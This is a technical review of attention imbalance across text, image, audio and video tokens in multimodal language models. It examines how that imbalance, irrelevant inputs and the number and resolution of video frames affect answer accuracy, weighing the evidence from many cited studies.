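Within images, there is some evidence of a bias towards the tokens closest to the instructions. *MCA-LLaVA* (2025) and *C^2ROPE* (2026) both report that the lower right of the image, which comes last in the sequence, interacts most with the instructions. According to *ASAP* (2026), RoPE penalizes image tokens near the top left. Li, Xue and colleagues also saw attention gather at the bottom of the image, but in a model they trained with matched norms, it gathered on the relevant regions instead. Position may create the bias, but other properties of the model evidently affect its strength.

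*Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold* (Jiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader tendency for text tokens to attend to the same image positions whatever the query. In LLaVA-NeXT, this tendency was strongest in the first two layers. The paper attributes it to softmax, which must put leftover attention somewhere, and to small asymmetries in position encoding that the model reinforces. It estimates the bias by averaging attention over all the text tokens. But if every word of a question concerns the same cup, this method will also count attention to the cup as a fixed bias.

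Distance doesn't explain why text as a whole gets more attention. The first tokens in the prompt are often the furthest from the question, yet they get some of the highest attention. In Park and colleagues' comparison, the speech and the page came before the same question and had similar token counts on Qwen3-Omni, but the speech got 2.3 times as much attention as the page. To separate the effect of distance from that of token count, an experiment would have to add tokens without widening the gap in position numbers between the existing tokens and the question. Neither the copying test nor the resolution example does this.

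### Facts in the text

Text may also get more attention because it contains information the model needs. The prompts for ChatTS include details of the task and the factors for converting rescaled measurements back to their original units, which the model may need for many steps of its answer. The audio prompts define the emotion-recognition task in words. Wu and colleagues suggest this as an additional cause of text dominance, since text got more than its share of attention in both models even without copied tokens. They acknowledge that they can't separate it from other causes, such as the training data.

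On this account, copying the time series would add no facts, so it shouldn't change the relative value of the text. A more direct test would keep the tokens fixed and move the scaling factors out of the prompt, or add irrelevant text of the same length. Wu and colleagues did neither. Park and colleagues used the same question wording for speech, page and text, so the wording can't explain the differences between the three in their experiment.

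### How much does the count explain?

The answer depends heavily on the input. For VideoLLaMA3's late-layer MDI of about 158, it also depends on how far the heads specialize. If every head attended to just one kind of token, the 154 video tokens per text token would account for almost all of that ratio. If all heads divided their attention in the same way, token count would account for none of it, and the text tokens' logits would have to be about 5 higher than the video tokens'. Wu and colleagues published averages over heads, which aren't enough to determine how far the heads specialize.

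The copying test gives a rough estimate of the effect of token count. Ten copies raised the MDI in the last two layers by a factor of 4.6 to 7.5, so it grew approximately as the token count to the power of 0.66–0.88. At that rate, 154 video tokens per text token would produce a factor of about 30 to 80, leaving a factor of 2 to 6 to be explained by other causes. This estimate applies results for exact copies in audio, time-series and graph models to real frames in a video model, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. But it suggests that token count is a major reason for the very high ratios in video.

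Token count explains little or none of the imbalance in ChatTS. It also can't explain why some inputs get so little total attention, since more tokens should raise the total if the logits stay the same. In Qwen3-Omni, a printed page had more than three times as many tokens as the same words in text but got a sixth of the attention, so its logits must have been lower. Of the proposed reasons for lower logits, training has the most direct support, because changing how the training examples were combined reduced the imbalance by a third while the images stayed the same.

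## Does the imbalance change what the model answers?

Researchers can't tell from attention alone whether a model used a picture to answer. The model can use a picture that gets little attention, or answer from what it learned in training even when the picture gets a lot. To find out, researchers have to change the input or the attention itself and see whether the answer changes.

### Removing the image

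Wu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMMU-Pro questions with and without the image. They sorted the questions by MDI (attention per text token divided by attention per image token), split them into five equal groups, and compared the two accuracies in each group.

| Group | MDI | Accuracy with the image | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest MDI | 0.7–1.8 | 15% | 20% |
| Highest MDI | 6.0–15.6 | 30% | 10% |

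Having the image generally helped more as MDI rose. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model attends least to images on the questions where images help most.

But the image tripled accuracy in the highest group, so the model was clearly using it there. It may have needed only a few image tokens. Suppose a question depends on one label in a diagram. The 10 image tokens that show the label get 20% of the attention, the other 566 image tokens share 10%, and 117 text tokens share 70%. The MDI is then 11.5, well inside the highest group, yet each token showing the label gets more than three times as much attention as the average text token. An experiment could raise attention to the image on these questions to distinguish neglect from efficient use. Accuracy should improve if the model was neglecting the image.

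Question length is another possible explanation. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 tokens for every image, so when text gets 60% of the attention, the MDI is 8.6 for a 100-token question and 2.2 for a 400-token one. Short questions may also depend more on the image, because they describe less of the problem in words.

The test also seems to be very small. Its accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 questions per group. If so, removing the image cut the correct answers in the highest group from six to two, and the "improvement" in the lowest group was a single question. Even if only four answers changed in the highest group, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

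Wu and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B two biology questions. On one, with an MDI of 2.3, the image got 54% of the attention and the model correctly identified cilia in a micrograph. On the other, with an MDI of 7.1, text got 72% of the attention and the model misidentified a labelled part of a neuron. These examples illustrate neglect but can't show how common it is. In the larger test, accuracy with the image was higher in the highest-MDI group than in the lowest.

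### Noticing a contradiction

Wu, Kale and Raghunathan changed the attention directly. They first took 500 photos, each with a question, and had GPT-4o write a description of each photo that contradicted it on the answer. They also made versions with two conflicting texts or two conflicting images. A model passed if GPT-4o judged that the model's response mentioned the contradiction.

Models noticed up to 90% of contradictions within one modality, but as few as 3% when one piece of evidence was text and the other an image. (These extremes seem to come from different models or settings, since the largest drop the study reports is 65%.) The models compared two images about as well as two texts, so weak vision doesn't explain the gap. Models also noticed contradictions between two English or two Chinese paragraphs up to five times as often as between an English paragraph and a Chinese one.

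A model may detect a contradiction but answer the question without mentioning it. Wu, Kale and Raghunathan therefore also told the models to report any conflict, and in another version asked them directly whether the two sources would give the same answer. Detection improved, but the gap remained.

They then added a constant $\epsilon$ to the attention scores of every token in the source that contributed less. If that source had a share $\sigma$ of a head's attention, its new share is

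$$\sigma' = \frac{\sigma e^{\epsilon}}{\sigma e^{\epsilon} + 1 - \sigma}$$

With $\epsilon = 1$, a share of 20% becomes 40%. Detection rose by 18 percentage points for text and images and by up to 43 points for English and Chinese. These gains are the best evidence that the balance of attention affects answers, because the prompt and the number of tokens stayed the same. They don't show that the number of tokens caused the imbalance.

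The effect also appears when both sources are of the same kind. Models tended to rely on the first source, and shifting attention to the second improved detection of contradictions. On ordinary visual questions, the benefit was small. Wu, Kale and Raghunathan tried values of $\epsilon$ from −1 to 1 on LLaVA-NeXT 8B, and more attention to the image raised accuracy by 1 point on one visual-reasoning benchmark and 2 on another. The benefit may be smaller here because many visual questions need only one source, while noticing a contradiction requires both.

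The researchers don't recommend making the contributions equal. In layers 11–14 of Llama-3, the Chinese paragraph contributed more than the English one, but the model's answers didn't rely on it more. They suspect these layers respond to Chinese without affecting the answer, so averaging contributions over all layers gives only a rough measure of reliance.

### Which source does the answer follow?

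Many models side with the text when it contradicts an image, as we would expect if low attention per image token meant that they ignored images. In *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) paired 2,000 photos with contradictory texts, after checking that every model could answer over 95% of the questions from either source alone. Most of the 20 models preferred the text. When LLaVA-1.5-7B followed one of the two sources, it chose the photo only 13.4% of the time. But Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 tended to follow the photo, and in all five model families compared by size, larger models followed photos more often.

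Total attention to the image fits these results better than the MDI does. In the last two layers, images got 54% of the attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 28% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In a sample of 100 conflicts, Qwen2.5-VL followed the photo 56% of the time and LLaVA 14%. But Qwen2.5-VL's MDI was 33 and LLaVA's was about 16, which would suggest that Qwen2.5-VL relies more on text. Even Qwen2.5-VL's corrected MDI of about 12 isn't very different from LLaVA's. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also found that the image's share of attention tracked the answers, but they compared only two models.

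Models that accept sound as well as text and images often choose the image when the three conflict. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of these omni-modal models on examples that combined a sentence such as "the bird is squawking", a picture of something else and a recording of a third thing. The models had to choose what each example was "mainly about" from three options, one for each input. Eight of the ten chose the image more than half the time. Gemini 3 Flash chose it in 82% of the 1,000 examples, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% and the text in 7%. The other two, Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B, each chose the text in 52%, but both chose the image more often than the text when there was no sound.

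The question has no right answer, though. A person who saw a photo with one short sentence might also say the example was mainly about the photo. The result shows that text dominance in attention doesn't force a model to follow the text, but it doesn't show that these models rely on images too much. Zhang, Ma and colleagues used texts written to support a specific wrong answer, which may have made the texts more persuasive.

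All the models chose sound least often. They chose it less than 21% of the time when all three inputs were present, and preferred text or an image when either was paired with sound. This fits poorly with the idea that attention measures reliance, because in Park and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-Omni, speech got more than four times as much attention as images at layer 2. The comparison isn't exact, since Yan and colleagues used mostly everyday sounds rather than speech. Preferences also seem to form later in the model. When Yan and colleagues trained a small classifier on each layer's vectors to predict which input a model would follow, it succeeded only from the middle layers onward.

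The order of the inputs can also reverse the preference. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models two passages that supported different wrong answers, one as text and the other as a picture of text. The table shows how often six of the models followed the picture, as a percentage of the cases in which they followed either passage. (A case counted only if the model gave the same answer three times.)

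| Model | Picture first, text second | Text first, picture second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 31% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16% | 87% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3% | 79% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 9% | 7% |

Eight of the 13 models changed which passage they favored when the order of the passages changed, although the number of tokens stayed the same. Most of them favored whichever passage came second, closer to the question. On another dataset, in which the two passages differed only in the name or phrase that answered the question, six models changed which passage they favored, and the preferences were usually weaker.

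Lee and colleagues also gave the models a single passage that contradicted what they had learned in training. Most models answered from the passage about as often when it was an image as when it was text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so more often with the image, 2.5 times as often on one dataset and 1.6 times on the other. So the preference for text found in older tests with photographs doesn't extend to all images.

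Some switching between sources is reasonable, since a model that can barely make out a shrunken video frame has a good reason to follow the text. In *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026), four models answered 82–87% of questions correctly from an image alone. As the researchers degraded the image, Qwen3's accuracy without text fell gradually, but when a text contradicted the image, its answers switched sharply to the text. *Beyond Fixed Biases* separates a model's stable preference from its uncertainty in each case, and finds that models follow a source less often as they become less certain about it relative to the other.

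Even an accurate description can make a model's answers worse. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) tested models on about 500 pictures of unusual scenes, with and without a true description. The description lowered accuracy by 8.4 to 13.6 points in GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-Thinking, but raised it in three other models, by as much as 20.7 points in Claude Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that following the text and ignoring the picture isn't the only problem, since a true description should then have helped all six models.

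### When attention and reliance come apart

Models also get visual questions wrong while attending strongly to the image. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which LLaVA-1.5 was asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body and wrongly answered "yes". Attention to the image was highest at the layer where the model produced that answer.

They then looked at many cases in which the model answered wrongly, and decoded an answer from each layer. The decoded answer was correct in only 7.7% of cases at the layer with the most attention to the image, and in 43% at the layer where attention varied most smoothly between neighbouring patches. So a lot of attention to an image doesn't guarantee a correct answer. But because every final answer in the sample was wrong, if attention tends to peak near the output, as it did in the cricket example, the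 answer decoded at the peak would nearly always be wrong too. Testing whether attention predicts errors would require including correct answers as well.

The information can also be inside the model without affecting the answer. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) showed three models pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. The models got almost every question about these pictures wrong. The researchers then used only ordinary pictures to train an image generator to redraw an image from a model's final-layer image tokens. People who counted the legs in the redrawn pictures found the altered number 93–98% of the time.

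This rules out the simplest explanation, that the image encoder lost the information about the extra leg. It doesn't show that the language model could easily have used that information, because the generator had its own trained network for extracting it. The same study also found the opposite failure, in which a model told to ignore a picture of a watermelon with a red rind still gave red as the rind's usual colour. Simply increasing attention to images would probably make that error more common.

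The attention a model gives an image sometimes matches how much it relies on that image. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), attention to images peaked at the start of an answer, then declined as the model attended more to its own reasoning. The researchers removed all the visual tokens at various points in the answer and at various depths in the model, and found that the model didn't need them for the whole answer. On video benchmarks, they could remove up to 65% of the prompt's tokens during generation without hurting performance. Low attention to the image late in an answer may do no harm, because the earlier words already contain what the model needs from it.

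In *MEDSYN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to diagnose 398 difficult medical cases from the patient's history, scans and other images. They then removed the history or replaced it with random tokens of the same length, to separate the effect of the text's meaning from the effect of its token count.

| Model | With the history | Random tokens instead | No history |
|---|---|---|---|
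| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 38.7% | 39.7% | 42.2% |
| Lingshu | 36.9% | 41.7% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.9% | 34.7% | 34.4% |

In Lingshu, the random tokens raised attention per image token, especially in the deeper layers, and the model got 19 more cases right. The number of tokens was the same, so the content of the real history must have drawn attention away from the images. The extra attention may have helped, but removing a history that suggested the wrong disease would help even without it. Qwen2.5-VL got only two or three more cases right.

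### Can extra sound or images make a model miss the text?

Adding non-text tokens reduces text's total share of attention, so a long recording or video might make a model miss a fact or an instruction in the prompt. Few studies have tested this directly. The closest is *When Silence Matters* (Li, Lin and Lee, 2025), which gave audio models text questions along with unrelated sound. The table shows accuracy on school maths problems (GSM8K) and science questions (ARC-Challenge), with five seconds of silence or noise, or a clip of music or everyday sounds.

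| Model and benchmark | No audio | Silence | Noise | Sound clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, maths | 79.2% | 79.2% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, science | 77.8% | 77.7% | 77.1% | 76.5% |
| Phi-4-multimodal, maths | 81.2% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 79.0% |
| Phi-4-multimodal, science | 78.8% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 75.4% |

Average accuracy fell only a little, but 9–17% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, depending on the model, benchmark and sound. With silence, Qwen2.5-Omni's maths score stayed the same because about 5% of the answers changed in each direction.

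Accuracy fell further as the silence or noise grew from 1 to 30 seconds, as expected if the added tokens compete with the question. But the number of tokens doesn't explain the whole effect, because louder noise hurt accuracy more than quiet noise of the same length, and replacing silence with equally long noise changed 5–16% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Li, Lin and Lee didn't test irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the instability may come from adding anything to the prompt.

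Irrelevant images can do more damage. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) added unrelated app screenshots to text questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 69.3% on OpenBookQA (elementary science questions), from 69.3% to 57.0% on MMLU (a broad knowledge test), and from 85.6% to 79.6% on ARC-Challenge.

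The content of an image matters too. LLaVA-1.5-7B uses the same number of tokens for every picture, but its accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 62.4% to 50.2% when a screenshot was added, compared with 56.4% for the most harmful of three other additions (an unrelated photo, a black canvas or a white canvas). The words and buttons in a screenshot may compete with the question in ways that a blank canvas doesn't.

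Irrelevant text can also interfere with questions about images. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added random Wikipedia passages to image questions, which generally lowered accuracy and shifted answers towards "no", especially when the prompt introduced the passage as a possible caption. In Cai and colleagues' tests, text that falsely linked a wrong option to the picture did far more harm. It could cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy at naming the object in a photo from 95.3% to 43.5%. They also tested unrelated text from scanned forms, which is more comparable to an unrelated screenshot than a deliberately misleading sentence is. This text barely changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the same task, from 99.3% to 99.2%. By that comparison, irrelevant images hurt this model more than irrelevant text did, although naming objects was also a much easier task for it.

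These inputs are tiny compared with a long video. Thirty seconds of silence adds about 750 tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, whereas the Qwen team's video tests allowed up to 224,000 tokens. *Document Haystack* (2025) uses longer inputs, hiding facts in documents of up to 200 pages. Models found the facts reliably at all lengths when given the documents as text, but much less reliably when given images of the pages. However, the facts themselves also changed from text to image, so the test measures how well models read pages, not whether images distract them from text.

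A direct test would increase a video from ten frames to a thousand while keeping a text fact and an instruction such as "answer in French" unchanged. The control would use irrelevant text with the same number of tokens. No such experiment seems to exist yet, so it is unclear whether long videos make models miss what the user wrote.

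## Do more video frames help or hurt?

Researchers have often tested how the number of frames affects models' accuracy on questions about the video itself. On long videos, extra frames usually raise accuracy by a few percentage points before the gains level off. In some tests accuracy then falls, and one proposed explanation is attention dilution. But adding frames can change the number of tokens in quite different ways from one experiment to another.

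### Three different experiments

The table starts from 64 frames in Qwen3-VL, where each token covers a 32-pixel square in a pair of frames.

| Experiment | Frames | Frame size | Tokens per pair | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 64 | 448 × 448 | 196 | 6,272 |
| More frames of the same size | 256 | 448 × 448 | 196 | 25,088 |
| More frames, same total | 256 | 224 × 224 | 49 | 6,272 |
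| Same frames, more tokens each | 64 | 896 × 896 | 784 | 25,088 |

Quadrupling the number of frames at the same frame size lets the model see new moments, but it also quadruples the video tokens competing for attention. If the total number of video tokens stays the same, the competition doesn't grow, so dilution can't explain a fall in accuracy, but each frame has only a quarter of the pixels. Quadrupling the pixels in each frame adds as many tokens as quadrupling the number of frames, but those tokens carry finer detail instead of new moments.

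Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran all three experiments in *IV-Bench*. Each question pairs a video of at least five minutes with a picture from outside the video, such as a photo of someone who may appear in it. At a fixed frame size, accuracy rose consistently in six open-weight models as the number of frames increased from 8 to 64. With 32 frames, accuracy also rose with resolution, but mostly at the low end. Raising the frame height from 144 to 240 pixels helped only two of the six models.

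The test held the total number of pixels roughly constant across seven combinations of frame count and size, from 8 frames 720 pixels high to 512 frames 72 pixels high. Qwen2.5-VL-7B generally did better with more frames, while the 72B version did about equally well with all seven combinations. The 7B model improved even though, for widescreen video, the 512 small frames contain 36% fewer pixels than the 8 large ones. It was weak on this benchmark, however, scoring 18.5% in the main test, where guessing gets about 10%. The 72B model's steady average could also hide changes in opposite directions. Some of the questions are about text in the video, which is hardly legible in a frame 72 pixels high, and losses on those may have offset gains elsewhere.

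### Gains that level off

Many tests raise the maximum number of frames while capping total tokens, which can mix the effect of extra frames with that of lower resolution. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen models this way in *VideoAuto-R1*, with a cap of 16K video tokens for the older model and 128K for the newer one. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Maximum frames | Video-MME | LongVideoBench | MVBench | VideoMMMU |
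|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64 | 63.1 | 59.7 | 67.0 | 54.6 |
| | 128 | 65.9 | 60.6 | 67.0 | 54.7 |
| | 256 | 66.0 | 60.9 | 67.1 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 61.0 |
| | 256 | 70.9 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 59.9 |
| | 2,048 | 72.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 59.8 |

Qwen2.5-VL gained 2.9 points on Video-MME between 64 and 256 frames, nearly all of it by 128. Its token cap allows about 512 tokens per pair of frames at 64 frames but only 128 at 256, which reduces each picture from roughly 840 × 480 pixels to 420 × 240. The lost detail may have roughly offset the benefit of the extra frames. Qwen3-VL, with eight times the token cap, was still improving on both long-video benchmarks at 2,048 frames.

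The flat results on MVBench are weak evidence about whether extra frames help or hurt. Its clips average 16 seconds, so at two frames a second a typical clip has only 32 frames, and raising the maximum above 64 adds none.

On VideoMMMU, which tests what a model can learn from instructional videos, accuracy fell by 1.9 points in Qwen2.5-VL and 1.2 in Qwen3-VL. It also fell by 1 to 2 points in the versions of both models that Liu and colleagues trained further. The test has 900 questions, so each fall is 9 to 18 answers, and chance could explain any one of them. Accuracy fell in all four models, but these results aren't independent, because the models are related and answered the same questions.

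Gains are even smaller for feature films. In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 628 questions about 61 films, using 64, 128 and 256 frames. No model gained more than 3.6 points, which is within the margin of error. In a 90-minute film, even 256 frames are 21 seconds apart, and they leave out the dialogue. Gemini 3 Flash scored 39.3% with 256 silent frames, 48.1% with only a transcript, and 61.1% with the full video and its sound. For these questions, the missing sound mattered much more than the number of frames.

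### Rises followed by falls

*Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin et al., 2026) tested models on 129 five-option multiple-choice questions about the order in which a named character changes outfits in an episode of *The Big Bang Theory*.

| Model | 8 frames | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.6% | 37.2% | 46.5% | 41.9% |
| InternVL2-8B | 38.0% | 38.0% | 41.1% | too long |
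| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 19.4% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 18.6% |

Only Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy showed a clear rise and fall, and the fall from 32 to 64 frames amounted to six fewer correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's accuracy stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing. InternVL2 couldn't process 64 frames because its context holds only 8,192 tokens.

The rise doesn't seem to come from better tracking of the character either. Al-Ratrout and colleagues replaced the name in each question with another character's and left the video and options unchanged. Qwen2.5-VL changed its answer 30.6% of the time with 16 frames and 28.2% with 32. So the extra frames may have helped it recognize outfits, but they didn't make its answers depend more on which character the question named.

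The pattern is more consistent for emotion recognition. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Video-LLaVA, on 495 videos of people showing one of 11 emotions, 45 for each emotion. They sampled between 1 and 25 frames a second and measured the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the emotions. All four models' scores peaked at about 5 frames a second and then fell, and Qwen2.5-VL eventually did worse than it had with one frame a second.

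The position of the peak makes sense for this task because some telling expressions last only 0.25 to 0.5 seconds. One frame a second would catch a quarter-second expression about a quarter of the time, while five frames a second would catch every one. At 25 frames a second, the model gets about six views of the same expression, which add hardly any new information. This redundancy explains why accuracy stops improving but not why it then falls.

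### Does model size decide the direction?

*Ambient @ EgoLongQA 2026* (Umapathi, 2026) describes a competition entry for answering questions about ten-minute videos from wearable cameras. Going from 100 to 400 frames lowered a 2B model's accuracy from 64.3% to 61.5%, but raised the accuracy of a system built on a 35B model by 11.2 points. Umapathi concludes that whether more frames help or hurt depends on the model's capacity.

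The evidence for that is weak. Umapathi reports that the small model's score fell by 4.4 percentage points, but the two scores differ by 2.8 points, or about 20 of 700 questions, and 4.4% is the relative decline. A model that always chose option C would also have scored 63.4% on the competition's validation set. If the comparison used that set, as the number of questions suggests, the small model did about as well at either frame count as it would have by always choosing C.

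The setups also differ in more than model size. The 35B model worked in a pipeline that samples three answers and, when they disagree, passes the question to another model that can retrieve clips from the video. Extra frames could have helped by making the three answers agree more often. Umapathi reports the size of the gain but not the underlying scores. The 35B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so its advantage in computation per token is smaller than its advantage in total size. A fair test would run both models alone on the same questions, with the correct answers spread evenly over the options.

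Larger frames did help the 2B model. After training it on small frames, Umapathi tested it on frames with about 6.6 times as many pixels, and it scored 5.8 points higher than it did on small frames. (The entry gives about 64 and 423 tokens per frame, which assumes 28-pixel squares. With the 32-pixel squares of Qwen3.5, the counts would be 49 and 324.) The test had only about 70 questions, so the gain amounts to about four questions.

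### Growing frames, detail and model size together

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Compute-Optimal Video Vision Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between frames, tokens per frame and model size. Suppose the language model has $x_N$ parameters and receives $x_T$ frames with $x_V$ tokens each. The image encoder has $x_M$ parameters and produces $x_W$ features per frame before the software shrinks them to $x_V$ tokens. The cost of one video is then approximately

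$$c = 2\,x_T\,(x_M x_W + x_N x_V)$$

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. The formula leaves out the question, the answer and the extra computation that attention requires in long sequences. Wang and colleagues used an encoder with 430 million parameters and 768 features per frame, so encoding a frame takes about 0.66 trillion operations before the language model runs. A 7.5B language model uses as much computation on 44 tokens, and a 1B model on 330.

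A fixed computing budget is therefore different from a fixed number of tokens. The table shows some of the combinations in the study that each require about 30 trillion operations.

| Language model | Frames | Tokens per frame | Total video tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 16 | 625 | 10,000 |
| 1B | 40 | 49 | 1,960 |
| 7.5B | 16 | 81 | 1,296 |
| 7.5B | 38 | 9 | 342 |

Encoding each extra frame uses part of the compute budget, so the total number of tokens falls as the number of frames rises. Wang and colleagues point out that studies that ignore the encoder's compute overestimate the benefit of more frames.

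They ran two sets of experiments, which together took about 100,000 hours on A100 processors. In the first, they started from a 7.5B model with 32 frames and 196 tokens per frame, then reduced one factor at a time, down to 1B parameters, 4 frames or 4 tokens per frame. They repeated this with 250,000, 500,000 and 1 million training examples. In the second, they compared different combinations at four fixed amounts of compute, from 2 to 30 trillion operations, with about 2 million examples. They trained a separate model for every combination, so each was tested with the number of frames it was trained on.

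They then fitted a formula for the error $f$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $k$ runs over the three factors:

$$f = \varepsilon + \sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{x_k^{a_k}} + \frac{1}{n^{d}}\left(\xi + \sum_k \beta_k x_k^{b_k}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error that remains however large the model, the input and the training set become. The first sum shrinks as the model or the input grows, with diminishing returns. More training data reduces everything in the brackets, where only the second sum, not $\xi$, depends on the size of the model or the input. If $b_k$ is positive, a larger input needs more training examples before it reduces the error.

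This formula allows accuracy to rise and then fall without any appeal to attention. Holding everything but one factor fixed, with both exponents positive, the error is lowest at

$$x_k^{*} = \left(\frac{a_k \alpha_k}{b_k \beta_k}\, n^{d}\right)^{1/(a_k + b_k)}$$

Beyond a certain input size, the difficulty of learning from a larger input outweighs the extra information. The best size grows with the amount of training data. In the fitted model, more data shifted the best combination towards more frames, more tokens per frame and a smaller language model.

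In the experiments, average accuracy generally rose with all three factors, with diminishing returns, and the best results came from increasing them together. Doubling the computation from 15 to 30 trillion operations hardly helped the 1B model but helped the 7.5B model substantially, so a small language model can limit the value of a detailed video. Adding frames generally helped more than adding tokens per frame, including on LongVideoBench, but tokens per frame helped more on PerceptionTest, which asks about fine details.

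The formula predicts the average over eight benchmarks well: when Wang and colleagues fitted it to their first set of experiments, its predictions for the second were off by 1.3% on average. But for LongVideoBench and Next-QA, the typical error was more than 3 points, which is larger than most of the frame effects in the other studies. They also tested only three sizes of language model and no more than 40 frames, so the advice to increase everything together is better supported than any recipe for hundreds of frames.

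### Why would accuracy fall?

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the fall in emotion recognition to redundant frames diluting attention, but they inferred this from accuracy and didn't measure attention. The other frame-count experiments described here also report accuracy, not attention. He, Liao and colleagues did measure attention, but while raising the resolution of still images.

Softmax alone doesn't explain why redundant frames would crowd out a brief expression. Denser sampling repeats the expression and the rest of the clip about equally, so the expression keeps about the same share of the attention to the video if the logits don't change. The text, including the question and the list of emotions, would lose attention, and this might do harm, but Agarwal and colleagues describe a different kind of dilution.

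Performance may also decline because the inputs are longer than those the model saw in training. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained on 2 frames does poorly with 64, and when they trained and tested models on the same number of frames, they found no general decline up to 32 frames. Agarwal and colleagues themselves attribute Video-LLaVA's collapse at 10 frames a second to its very small context window. But the matched experiments stop at about the number of frames where some of the declines begin. Training on several hundred frames at a time would show whether the declines disappear.

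Lower resolution could explain Qwen2.5-VL's loss on VideoMMMU, where the videos include blackboards full of equations. It is a weaker explanation for Qwen3-VL, which also lost about a point between 64 and 256 frames. Even at 256 frames, Qwen3-VL's cap allows about 1,024 tokens per pair of frames, so a 1280 × 720 picture, which takes about 900, would fit without being shrunk. In the emotion test, the software may have shrunk the faces at high frame rates if the clips reached a limit on total pixels, and the effect of that would be hard to tell apart from dilution.

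Irrelevant frames may also distract the model. Al-Ratrout and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the 16 evenly spaced frames with one frame from each period in which the character wore a new outfit. On *The Big Bang Theory*, this removed most of the irrelevant material, yet accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points in two models and didn't change in the third. Irrelevant content therefore doesn't seem to have been the main problem at 16 frames, though it could still matter with several hundred.

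Extra frames also do little for a model that ignores how one frame leads to the next. When Agarwal and colleagues shuffled the frames, Qwen2.5-VL's F1 score hardly changed (0.245 in order and 0.251 shuffled), while a specialized video classifier's fell from 0.360 to 0.304. For *Time Blindness* (2025), Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues made videos in which each frame looks like random dots and a word or object appears only through the dots' movement. People identified 98% of these words and objects, and every model tested, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%. Sparse sampling may have removed some of the movement before it reached the models, but denser sampling might not be enough for Qwen3-VL, because its encoder keeps so little of the difference between paired frames.

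### Choosing frames with the question in mind

Instead of sending more frames, software can use the question to decide which ones to send. How much this could help depends on how likely evenly spaced frames are to miss the relevant moment. If the moment lasts $e$ seconds in a video of $L$ seconds, the chance that at least one of $T$ evenly spaced frames shows it is about

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{e\,T}{L}\right)$$

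If a one-hour video is sampled at evenly spaced frames, the chance that at least one frame falls within a ten-second event is 18% with 64 frames and 71% with 256. With 2,048 frames, it is certain. Selecting frames therefore helps most when the video is long and the number of frames is small, provided that the selector finds the event more often than even spacing does.

Al-Ratrout and colleagues replaced the 16 evenly spaced frames with hand-picked ones, which shows how large the benefit can be. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

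| Show | Gap between evenly spaced frames | InternVL2-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 73 seconds | −3.9 | −3.1 | 0.0 |
| *Friends* | 92 seconds | +1.5 | +7.2 | +1.2 |
| *Castle* | 155 seconds | +20.4 | +19.3 | +9.7 |

The benefit grew with the gap between frames, as the formula suggests. But the researchers chose the frames using the same annotations that supplied the correct answers. A real selector would have to find the frames without those annotations, so these gains are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. The number of frames also varied with the number of outfits, so the budgets weren't strictly equal.

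Agarwal and colleagues make a closer comparison by testing an actual selector, a 2025 method called Temporal Chain of Thought, in which the model itself looks for relevant frames. Using Qwen2.5-VL in a matched setup, selection scored 0.241 and evenly spaced frames 0.245 on one emotion dataset. On another, the scores were 0.450 and 0.455. The differences are tiny, and selection has little chance to help on short clips of faces, because one frame a second already covers the whole clip and a coarse search can miss a quarter-second smile.

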